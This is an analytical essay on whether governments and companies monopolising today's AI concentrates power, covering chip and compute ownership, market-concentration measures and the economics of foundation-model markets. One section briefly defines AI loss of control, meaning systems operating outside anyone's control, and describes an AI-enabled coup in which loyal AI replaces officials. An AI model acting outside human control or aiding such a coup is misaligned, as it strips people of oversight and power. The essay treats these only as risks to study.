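# Monopolisation of existing AI by governments and corporations as a near-term power risk

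## What it means to monopolise existing AI, and why some call it a near-term risk

Monopolisation of existing artificial intelligence (AI) means that a few companies and governments gain control of the AI systems already in use, and of the chips, data centres and data those systems need. People who call it a near-term risk argue that it can concentrate economic and political power without further major advances in the technology. They worry about companies owning systems and resources that everyone else must rent, and about governments using AI to watch their citizens.

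Many specialists share the concern. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed a panel of experts on the future of European AI governance. When asked about risks to democratic societies, 55% were especially worried about concentration of power and 46% about disinformation. Several added that near- to middle-term societal risks troubled them more than long-term threats to human existence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a similar exercise with 272 experts, also lists the centralisation of power among the risks of AI. One comment in it describes centralisation as already happening, but the support given is a hypothetical case in which the three largest AI companies sell data to a government that uses it for surveillance. A hypothetical case can explain how power might be centralised but cannot show that this is happening, and a poll of experts measures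 only how worried they are. Testing whether centralisation is already under way requires more precise terms.

### Near-term AI and power

Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, defines near-term AI as AI that already exists or is being built with a clear path to deployment. This excludes anything that depends on a major research breakthrough. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence, and medium-term AI lies between the two. Baum acknowledges that words such as "clear" and "major" are vague, and that the contents of each category change over time. The large language models and AI agents that spread after 2020 are near-term AI today, however Baum would have classified them in 2020.

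Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object that researchers use the distinction ambiguously and inconsistently. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, acknowledge such criticism but adopt Baum's terms because they consider them useful when precisely defined. Baum points out that the B-52H bomber dates from the 1960s and is due to fly through the 2050s, so near-term AI fitted to it now could stay in service for decades. Baum defines near-term AI by feasibility and long-term AI by capability, so the two could arrive close together, and the label "near-term" does not imply that human-level AI is far off.

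Power is an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even against resistance. Stead and Hobbs (2026) adapted this definition in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance. Their version replaces probability with ability and also covers outcomes that nobody resists. For example, a company that can set the terms on which every hospital buys software has power over hospitals, even if no hospital complains.

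Stead and Hobbs are mainly concerned with extreme AI-driven power concentration, which they define as AI letting one actor or a small group gain enough power to severely disempower most people, in a way that becomes entrenched and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. They list several routes to entrenchment, including a society's dependence on AI systems that it can no longer replace. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence over the future and any realistic means of regaining it. Both definitions set a high enough bar to exclude a government that spies on its opponents and a company whose market dominance customers, courts or voters can still undo.

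### Four meanings of monopoly

According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), American courts use the term "monopoly" for a firm with significant and durable market power, even if it is not the only seller. Market power is the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing customers to rivals. Courts typically do not find monopoly power in a firm with less than half the sales in its market, and some have required a much larger share. A firm with monopoly power has broken no law if it won its position with a better product.

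Concentration is the degree to which a few actors hold most of a resource or market. High concentration is a reason to look for market power, but it does not by itself show that anyone can abuse their position.

"Monopoly" also has a meaning that has little to do with selling. A government can monopolise a tool by reserving it for itself by law, in the same sense that the state has a monopoly on force. Writers on AI often don't distinguish between these meanings. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use "monopolized" broadly to mean that fewer actors control AI capabilities.

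A market can be highly concentrated without any company having much market power, as a dispute over cinemas in Las Vegas showed. Raymond Syufy opened a six-screen theatre there in 1981 and bought out three competitors between 1982 and 1984. In 1985 he took 93% of the city's box office for first-run films. As Kozinski (1990) recounts in *United States of America v. Syufy Enterprises*, a small rival then opened three multiplexes within 13 months, and by December 1986 it had more screens than Syufy. By early 1988 his share of the box office had dropped to 75%. The US Department of Justice lost its case against him. Kozinski, the judge who wrote the opinion, measured market power by "the ability to maintain market share", which Syufy lacked because anyone could build a cinema.

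The opinion also lists features that might have led to the opposite result, none of which the cinemas had: government licensing, heavy upfront investment, control of a scarce commodity, and exclusive contracts that lock out newcomers. AI has at least one of these, since *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) reports that building the industry's basic components takes large upfront investment. A firm with 90% of an AI market therefore could not rely on Syufy alone to defend itself.

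The US company Clearview AI comes close to offering a tool that only governments may lawfully use. It built a database of more than three billion faceprints from online images and offered access to police forces, companies and wealthy individuals. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups sued it in Illinois, and a consent order ended the case in May 2022. The order permanently bars Clearview from giving most private entities access to the database anywhere in the United States. It bars sales to state and local police only in Illinois, and only for five years. Police elsewhere in the country can therefore search for faces in a way that most businesses cannot.

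None of the economic measures would capture this change in the balance of power between the state and the people it can identify. Clearview may have competitors, and a police force may pay a competitive price. The change is also harder to judge than a price rise, because the groups that brought the case wanted to protect privacy, and shutting out private users does protect it.

In AI, the answer also depends on which part of the supply chain one examines. Specialist manufacturers make advanced chips, often to another company's design. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres and rent out compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. Developers use compute and data to train foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, and software firms build products on top of them. Frost and colleagues, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, divide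 the chain slightly differently, into five layers: compute (the chips themselves), infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. The listed US giants were active in two layers each on average in the early 2000s and are now active in three or four, while manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan remain more specialised. A layer that others cannot do without or easily replace is called a chokepoint.

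Suppose five companies sell rival models and all five run them on one company's chips. Customers who dislike one model can switch to another, and the five may compete hard. Frost and colleagues do find fierce competition among the largest AI firms. But if no substitute for the chips exists, the chip company can raise the price for all five developers, and some of the cost will reach users whichever model they choose. If it also sells a model of its own, it can keep chips from the others. Economists call it foreclosure when a firm uses control of one layer of an industry to shut rivals out of another. Someone who counted only the models would miss both problems. Still, being the only chip supplier isn't enough to give a company this power. If the developers could all move to a different chip within a year, the supplier would be in much the same position as Syufy.

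### How existing AI can shift power

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wanted to connect the present harms of AI with the study of existential risks, which threaten humanity's long-term potential. They borrow the idea of a risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor may not be a catastrophe in itself, but it makes one more likely or leaves people less able to respond. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push the combatants towards nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen propose that existing AI can also be a risk factor, and much of their case depends on three relationships.

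Some worry about an arms race between states. Governments that think AI will decide which country dominates may neglect safety, cooperate less, and divert money and attention from other dangers. This belief can do harm whether or not power is actually shifting between states.

The issue between states and corporations is which can make the other comply. In February 2021 the Australian government proposed a law to make platforms such as Facebook and Google pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, before the parties reached an agreement. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also compare the annual revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, with the size of national economies. Alphabet's $183 billion would rank 54th, but this overstates its relative size, because revenue counts all of a firm's sales while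 gross domestic product counts only the value a country adds. The Australian episode is better evidence of corporate power, though it shows only that the companies had leverage over the government, not control of it.

Surveillance is the concern between states and citizens. Tools such as facial recognition and predictive policing let governments know more about individuals and give them more power over those individuals. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that the law has not kept up, even in strong democracies. Companies develop many of the systems that governments buy, and Amazon's doorbell-camera business, Ring, had partnerships with more than 2,000 US police departments.

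In most of these accounts, AI contributes to disaster indirectly. For instance, an arms race raises the chance of war, and corporate lobbying can weaken the political decisions needed to deal with a pandemic or climate change. Surveillance has the most direct link, because a repressive regime that used it to make itself permanent would already be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, even if everyone survived.

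Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen nevertheless tentatively suggest that relations between states matter more. In their causal diagram, those relations affect five of six sources of existential risk, while surveillance affects only one. They call such deductions speculative, which seems right, because the diagram shows causal links but not how likely each one is. Their subject is also broader than monopoly, since AI can shift power between two actors without concentrating it overall.

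### Loss of control and AI-enabled coups

Monopolised AI may work exactly as its owner wishes, and the worry is that nobody else can do much to restrain the owner. When AI researchers speak of losing control, they usually mean the opposite problem, in which nobody controls the AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) takes its definition of loss of control from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which describes general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

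Grey and Segerie therefore keep power concentration separate from misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that their makers did not intend. They class it as a systemic risk, which can arise without any AI system behaving badly. This classification fits companies better than governments. Grey and Segerie define systemic risks as effects that no single actor intended, but a ministry that buys facial recognition to track dissidents intends the result, which makes it misuse by their own definitions. They accept that many risks belong to more than one category, and the monopolisation of AI seems to be one of them.

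A coup using far more capable AI is also a different scenario. Stead and Hobbs describe how a leader might use loyal AI systems to replace the generals and senior officials on whom rulers have historically relied. The AI would have to be able to do those people's work. Such a coup could also happen quickly if one laboratory's systems began to improve themselves and pulled ahead of the rest. The argument for a near-term risk depends on neither development. Governments can buy cameras and companies can buy data centres that use today's technology, and power may shift through ordinary contracts and purchases over several years.

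### The argument in seven premises

Sienicki and Sienicki caution that evidence for one step on a path to catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path, so this section sets out the near-term claim one step at a time.

1. Few actors hold the key resources. A small number of companies and governments control the chips, the compute, the data and the leading models.
2. Their lead lasts. Rivals cannot enter the market, catch up or find substitutes soon enough to take the advantage away.
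3. Economic dominance yields political influence. Companies that dominate AI can use their position to shape laws, public spending and public debate.
4. AI cheapens surveillance and coercion. A government can watch and pressure more people with fewer staff.
5. Governments and firms can combine or commandeer each other's capacities. A state can buy or demand a company's data and models, and a company can draw on the state's money and protection.
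6. Existing checks respond too slowly. By the time courts, regulators, legislatures or voters act, the new arrangement is hard to undo.
7. The resulting power persists as AI improves. Those who gain from today's systems keep their advantage when better ones arrive.

If all seven hold, existing AI can concentrate power in a few companies and governments before more advanced systems appear, and that power can become so entrenched that nobody can effectively challenge or remove those who hold it.

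Parts of the argument can hold without the others. A government could use AI to repress its citizens even if it bought every tool in a competitive market, and a dominant AI company could gain political influence in a country with no AI surveillance. Entrenchment requires much more, because a court or legislature that acted in time would prevent it, as would a new generation of AI that put different companies and governments in the lead.

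## Who owns the chips, the computing capacity and the leading models

The case that a few actors hold the key resources is strongest at the start of the AI supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC, which uses these machines, makes most of Nvidia's processors and also supplies its rivals, according to the Hindustan Times article *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google*. AI chips also need fast memory, which Nvidia buys mainly from SK Hynix in South Korea.

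A customer who leaves Nvidia for a rival may therefore still depend on TSMC. The rival may also have no chips available, so the customer would have to wait. The think tank CNAS (2026) found that chip production had begun to limit the growth of AI compute in 2026, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

### Why estimates of Nvidia's share differ

Nvidia, a US company, designs the most widely used AI chips. Estimates of its market share range from about 60% to more than 90%, mostly because people count different things.

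The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounted for 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chip designers shipped between April and June 2026. Google had 25.4%, Amazon 4.6%, AMD 4.1% and China's Huawei 3.2%. Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres, and many other estimates leave those chips out. Without them, Nvidia's share in Epoch's estimates would be about 90%.

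Other estimates count revenue. Mreža's *Tržišni udjeli prihoda od AI-ja i podatkovnih centara* gives Nvidia 86% for late 2025, but compares it only with AMD and Intel. Nvidia's share depends on which rivals are included. Hindustan Times puts Nvidia's data-centre revenue at $89 billion in the three months to July 2026 and AMD's at $8.5 billion in the three months to September, which gives Nvidia 91% of the two companies' total. Broadcom, which helps Google make its chips, earned $16.7 billion from AI chips in the three months to August, and including it cuts Nvidia's share to 78%. Even 78% overstates Nvidia's share of computing power, because Nvidia's customers pay its profit margin, while Google designs its own chips and pays only its suppliers.

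Marketplace's *Nvidia's leadership shakeup could cost the company's chip dominance* (2026) gives less explanation for its range of 70% to 90%, but adds that Nvidia's share has slipped in the past year or so. The 92% figure in Kundu's *Nvidia dominates discrete GPU market with 92% share* covers a different market, graphics cards for personal computers.

Epoch usually measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. Its newer index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when it runs AI agents, which also depends on memory and the links between chips. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73% of this capacity by mid-2026, compared with 50% of peak computing power. The index is theoretical, and in a test with one model, a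 Blackwell system achieved about half the predicted output.

Computing power seems a better measure than revenue of who holds the resource, and there is little reason to exclude Google. Google rents its chips to other companies and, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*, also sells them for use in customers' own data centres.

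Nvidia's share of new computing power probably fell after June. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by only about a fifth between its July and October quarters. The shift is larger in contracts for future computing. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* reports a JPMorgan estimate that Nvidia's share of such contracts with leading AI developers is 39%, down from more than 80% in 2023–2025.

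### Measuring concentration in AI chips

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the results. Squaring gives large firms far more weight than small ones. A market with a single seller scores 10,000, and one with a hundred equal sellers scores 100.

Between April and June 2026, the market for AI chips scored about 4,600 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A market with slightly more than two equal sellers would score the same. Nvidia's 62.5% share contributes 3,906 points and Google's 25.4% contributes 645, for a total of 4,551. The rest of the score is based on Epoch's figures for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The remaining 12.1% of the market would add almost nothing if hundreds of tiny firms shared it, and 146 points if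 one firm had all of it, so the index must be between 4,551 and about 4,698.

The 2023 merger guidelines from the US Department of Justice and the FTC class a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500. The AI chip market is far above both. Authorities use the threshold to identify mergers that may harm competition.

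The score depends heavily on what counts as part of the market. If Google's and Amazon's chips were excluded, it would be about 8,100. It also doesn't reflect the sellers' shared dependence on TSMC, how quickly customers could switch, or how quickly new firms could enter. Syufy, the Las Vegas cinema owner, won in court because new competitors could easily enter the market.

### Who owns the compute

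Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google first, with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or roughly a quarter of the total. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the five a lower share of about two-thirds, up from about 60%. Both sets of figures show a modest rise, but the exact share is uncertain by at least a few percentage points.

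Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they own, so Epoch AI infers the numbers. It first estimates each chip designer's sales, mostly from revenue and average prices, and converts them into H100-equivalents. It then divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia has said that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers. Epoch splits that half among them using analysts' estimates, and checks the result against what they spend on buildings and equipment. It assigns the chips Google and Amazon design to those two companies, and all of Huawei's to Chinese customers.

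These estimates can change a lot. In January 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's chips by 36%. In March it cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. The unit is also imperfect, because two chips with the same peak speed can perform differently in practice.

Epoch left the first quarter of 2026 out of its 71% analysis because the data were not final, but sales offer a rough guide to what has happened since. The investor Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, reports that hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion (56%) of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in its latest quarter. If they bought the same share of Nvidia's chips between April and June, and kept all of Google's and Amazon's chips, they acquired around two-thirds of that quarter's new compute.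 This is close to the share they already held, so there is no sign of a sharp change.

Although five companies own 71%, the index is much lower for owners than for chip designers. Google's one-quarter share contributes 625 points. If the other four split their 46% equally, they would add 529. The remaining owners are small, so the total would be around 1,200, well below the 1,800 threshold, though an uneven split would raise it somewhat.

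The wider cloud market looks similar. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon had 26% of spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза*. Their combined 61% is almost the same as a year earlier, when Computer Weekly's *Hyperscaler datacentres set to dominate by 2031* put them at 29%, 20% and 13%. These figures include ordinary storage and web hosting as well as AI.

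Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest US hyperscalers. The 5% figure excludes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips smuggled past US export controls. Epoch estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. The world total was about 20 million, so including smuggled chips could bring China's share to between 6% and 13%. Using customs and production data to track chips by location rather than ownership, Epoch finds that about 10% of the compute added since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

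Governments appear in these estimates mostly as sponsors. Nvidia attributes 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", a loose term for projects meant to make countries other than the US more capable or independent in AI. Governments generally champion these projects, but corporations own them. Epoch's China category covers companies based there and does not imply state ownership. Governments have more influence over who may buy chips. US export controls keep Nvidia's most advanced products out of China, and the company's latest forecast assumes no revenue from data-centre chips there.

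### Who uses the compute

Chip ownership figures can mislead about how much compute AI developers have, because some of the largest developers own almost no chips. OpenAI rents compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company, so neither developer appears as a major owner. The figures can also overstate Google DeepMind's compute, because its parent company owns more AI compute than anyone else but rents much of it to outside customers and uses some for other products.

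Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers had available in December 2025 for research and for training and running their models.

| Developer | Central estimate (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
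| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI's figure is better supported than most because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. For DeepMind and Meta, Epoch has to guess how the parent company divides its chips.

The five developers together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the total depends on how many chips were actually running, since newly delivered chips take weeks or months to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. The five developers' share would be 38% in the first case and 51% in the second. Epoch thinks they probably used less than half. The remaining chips ran smaller developers'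 models, open-weight models, and systems such as those that choose posts and adverts on social media.

These estimates exclude the chips that cloud companies use to offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services. Including them might add about 25% to each developer's total. OpenAI's compute grew roughly fourfold in 2025, while global compute tripled, so its share rose.

Owning compute and using it bring different kinds of power. An owner can raise prices or favour its own models, while a developer decides what to train and whom to serve. Some developers rent from direct competitors, as when Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay xAI, now part of SpaceX, up to $15 billion a year for the use of one whole data centre and part of another. OpenAI and Anthropic each have several suppliers, which makes it harder for any one supplier to dictate terms. But the price of renting AI chips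 had risen by about 30% by May 2026, so having several suppliers did not protect customers from a general shortage.

### How far the leading models are ahead

Fewer companies lead in AI models than own large amounts of compute, but others are close behind. In May 2026 Epoch AI considered OpenAI and Anthropic the leaders in coding agents. It considered Google DeepMind behind but still competitive, and Meta was spending heavily to catch up. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) lists Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek as Chinese developers whose models ranked highly by late 2026.

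How far Chinese models trail US ones depends on the test. Heffernan cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the top US model 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one in March 2026 on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. That percentage is hard to interpret because Arena scores work like chess ratings, but the underlying 39-point difference means people would prefer the US model in about 56% of direct comparisons. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, uses broader evidence and puts the US lead at around six and a half months. A joint US and UK assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest US models in cyber capabilities.

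Several leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone with enough compute can run them. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

A lag of a few months can still leave a large difference in ability. Using another index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model scored 60.

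Some tests show longer delays. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune their models to public questions, or train on them by accident, so the private results may be more accurate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and about seven months on a test of furniture assembly.

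Each company's share of AI use depends on whether one counts people, money or text. OpenAI's products reach around a billion people. Anthropic has grown very quickly in business spending, with its annualised revenue rising from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Later data from the financial technology company Ramp, reported by the newsletter mtslive, show that business spending has risen 82% on OpenAI's models and 76% on Anthropic's since the start of the third quarter. These are growth rates among Ramp's customers, so they do not show which company has the larger share.

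The leader changes again when usage is measured by the amount of text models process. Chinese models have often processed the most text on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers choose between many companies' models. Heffernan attributes this to low prices and open weights. OpenRouter is popular with developers who compare prices, so its rankings are a poor guide to what the general public or large companies use.

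## Whether a lead in AI turns into lasting market power

A lead in AI gives a company lasting market power only if rivals cannot catch up or customers cannot easily leave. The leading models are just a few months ahead of their nearest rivals, so any lasting advantage has to come from something else. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) explains how a market for foundation models that starts with many competitors could end up with one dominant firm. Its market data date from 2024, but most of the mechanisms it describes can be tested against evidence from 2026.

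### High fixed costs and low running costs

A developer pays to train a model once, however many people go on to use it. Adapting the model to a particular field adds a smaller fixed cost, and answering each request costs little. The average cost of a unit sold is

F/q + c

where F is the fixed cost, q is the number of units sold and c is the cost of supplying one more unit.

Suppose the fixed cost of training a model, F, is $1 billion, the cost of serving each unit, c, is $1, and customers buy 1 billion units. A single firm that serves everyone has an average cost of $2 per unit. If two firms each train their own model and sell 500 million units, each has an average cost of $3. Together they spend $3 billion on what one firm could supply for $2 billion. Economists call a market like this a natural monopoly.

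Price competition makes things worse for the two firms. Say both charge $3 and break even. If one cuts its price to $2.90 and wins every customer, it takes in $2.9 billion and spends $2 billion. The other firm cannot get back the $1 billion it spent on training, so it would rather sell at any price above $1 than sell nothing, and it cuts its price too. The cuts stop only near $1, where revenue covers only running costs and each firm has lost its $1 billion. A firm that expects this may never enter the market, leaving the other free to charge well over $2.

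Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to this in late 2024, when many observers believed that the leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs. Anthropic's margin has since widened a great deal. The company disclosed its finances in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.29 billion. That left 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after those costs, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Spending on compute for training, research and internal use, the closest equivalent to F, was at least $5.93 billion.

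In practice, prices can stay well above running costs. Either developer in the example could serve the whole market, but Anthropic reports that demand has consistently exceeded its compute. A firm that cannot take on more customers gains little by undercutting its rivals. Models also differ, and some customers will pay extra for the one they prefer. Several developers can therefore recover their fixed costs at the same time, at least while compute is scarce.

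The number of developers that can survive depends on whether F grows faster than the money available to pay for it. If customers pay $12 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and staying competitive costs each developer $2 billion a year (F), the market has room for six firms. If F then triples every year while the available money doubles, there is room for four firms after one year and two after two years.

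Korinek and Vipra cited an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems had roughly tripled each year over 15 years, and considered it unclear whether costs or expected profits would rise faster from then on. Anthropic's revenue has so far grown faster than its research and development spending, rising 14-fold in a year while that spending rose about fivefold. But its five largest compute contracts by stated amount would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the compute is delivered, more than twice its annualised revenue in mid-2026.

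Large developers also benefit from economies of scope, meaning that making several products together costs less than making them separately. One model can edit text, write code and answer health questions, so its developer can spread the cost of training over many industries. A specialist that trains its own model has to recover the full cost from a single industry.

Newcomers are also short of compute, data and skilled staff. By 2024, 79% of US news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-collecting software, and companies such as Google and Meta had large stores of videos and posts that others could not freely use. Developers can replace some of the missing data with AI-generated text, but generating it takes more compute. Researchers prefer to work where compute is plentiful, so a newcomer has to pay them more to move.

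These costs did not keep out newcomers with enough money. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its model ranked among the top three on a public leaderboard. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a significant lead over every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4.

### How a market could tip to one firm

A market tips when a small lead makes it easier to gain a larger one, until one firm, or very few, has most of the customers. Korinek and Vipra compare foundation models with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, and the few survivors went on to earn monopoly profits. Social networks benefit from network effects, because people want to join the network their friends use. A ChatGPT user gains little when another person signs up, so these effects are much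 weaker for AI models, and a lead in AI would have to grow in other ways.

One way a lead in AI can turn into lasting market power is through user data. A developer can see from users' conversations where its model succeeds and fails, and can train a better version on them. The better version attracts more users, who supply more data. A rival with fewer users has less to learn from and falls further behind.

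The strength of this loop depends on how much the extra data are worth. Korinek and Vipra do not regard user data as the main source of improvements in models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if the value of additional data falls quickly enough. For example, if a developer learns to fix 100 kinds of error from its first million conversations but only ten more from its second million, a newcomer would learn far more from its first million than the leader would from its second.

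Data also go out of date. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which equal competitors can coexist as long as developers do not learn from user data much faster than the data lose their value. If learning outpaces that loss by more than a certain threshold, a small lead grows until one firm takes the market. The theory does not establish whether the real industry is above that threshold.

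Zhang and Zhang also find a "Red Queen effect", in which a leader that stops investing loses value quickly because customers judge its model against the others on offer. Anthropic seems to see its position this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve its AI. Companies routinely warn investors of dangers, but this warning is hard to reconcile with a secure lead.

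Switching costs can protect a leader even if its model stops improving. A law firm might build a tool for checking contracts on one developer's model. Its staff would write instructions that suit the model, test the tool on old contracts and learn which mistakes to expect. They would have to redo much of this work for a different model. If moving costs $300,000 and saves $100,000 a year, the firm would take three years to break even. Its current developer can therefore charge somewhat more than a rival without losing the firm's business.

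Anthropic's customers tend to stay. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier would be spending about $900 by September 2026, even after counting those who cut back or left. Lock-in could explain this, but so could customers liking the product and finding new uses for it. A better test would be whether they stay when a rival offers a clearly better or cheaper model. Some companies, such as the maker of the coding tool Cursor, limit lock-in by using several models from the start.

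Control of distribution is a third source of advantage. A company that owns an office suite or an email service can build its own model into the product, and users would have to make an effort to try another. Google and Microsoft have both done this. Gans points out in *Is market power in AI inevitable?* that an established firm's AI can be hard to dislodge even when it is inferior, if it is part of a popular platform.

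OpenAI shows that a developer can reach around a billion people without owning a major operating system or office suite, although Microsoft helped by building OpenAI's models into its own products. But reaching customers can be expensive. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 19 cents of every dollar of revenue on partner fees and its own marketing combined, compared with about 15 cents on serving customers.

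### When vertical integration helps customers

Vertical integration means one firm owns several layers of the supply chain. Its main benefit to customers is that it can remove a profit margin. Suppose a chatbot company rents a model that costs its developer $2 per unit to run. The chatbot company would sell nothing at $10 per unit, and one more unit for each dollar it cuts from the price. The developer makes the most profit by charging the chatbot company $6, and the chatbot company then does best by charging users $8. It sells two units, and the two firms make $12 between them. If they merged, they would make the most profit by lowering the price to users to $6, selling four units and making $16.

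But the merged firm could also shut out competitors (foreclosure) by refusing to supply its model to other chatbot companies or to offer other developers' models in its own chatbot. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra worried about Microsoft, which was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier while developing competing models. OpenAI now also rents compute from Oracle and CoreWeave, so Microsoft has less power over it.

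Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* to work out when a merger does more good than harm. In the model's first period, an established developer sells access to its AI model to a software company, which adapts it for users. In the second period, a new developer offers a rival AI model with the same basic ability for a low fee, and the software company decides whether to switch.

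Experience makes it cheaper for the software company to keep working with the established developer's model. On the other hand, any technical information and tools that the established developer has published also make the rival easier to adopt, because the software company can reuse them. When the two developers' terms in the second period are the same, the software company stays if

kQ ≥ η

where Q is how much people used the product in the first period, k is how strongly that use lowers the cost of further work on the same model, and η is how much the established developer has published.

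The established developer's best strategy depends on how much experience matters (k). If it matters little, the developer charges a high fee, publishes as much as it can and lets the software company leave. If it matters more, the developer keeps the high fee but publishes less, to make leaving harder. If it matters a great deal, the developer cuts its fee to encourage early use, because the experience the software company gains will keep it from leaving.

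A merger between the established developer and the software company removes the fee between them, which makes it worthwhile to adapt the model further. It also rules out switching, because Xu and colleagues assume in their main analysis that the merged firm never uses the rival. The table applies their formulas to one of their numerical examples, with use measured in arbitrary units.

| Effect of experience | Period | Use if separate | Use if merged |
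|---|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | First | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| None (k = 0) | Second | 14.1 | 6.3 |
| Strong (k = 0.25) | First | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Strong (k = 0.25) | Second | 12.9 | 16.0 |

If experience has no effect, the merger doubles use in the first period but cuts it by more than half in the second, because users lose a rival that would have been cheaper to adapt. If the effect is strong, the software company would have stayed anyway, so users lose nothing and use rises in both periods. With these numbers, users gain overall once the strength of the effect, k, is above about 0.17.

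Users can therefore benefit from a merger even when the established developer is hard to displace. They benefit more if the merged firm can use the rival for some work, so competition authorities have reason to ask whether a deal cuts off access to other models. The main weakness of the analysis is that it treats the two AI models as equally capable, when a much better rival could win the software company over despite its experience. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring k by giving teams with different amounts of experience the same new task, which would help show how far their results apply to real companies.

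### Falling model prices and rising chip rents

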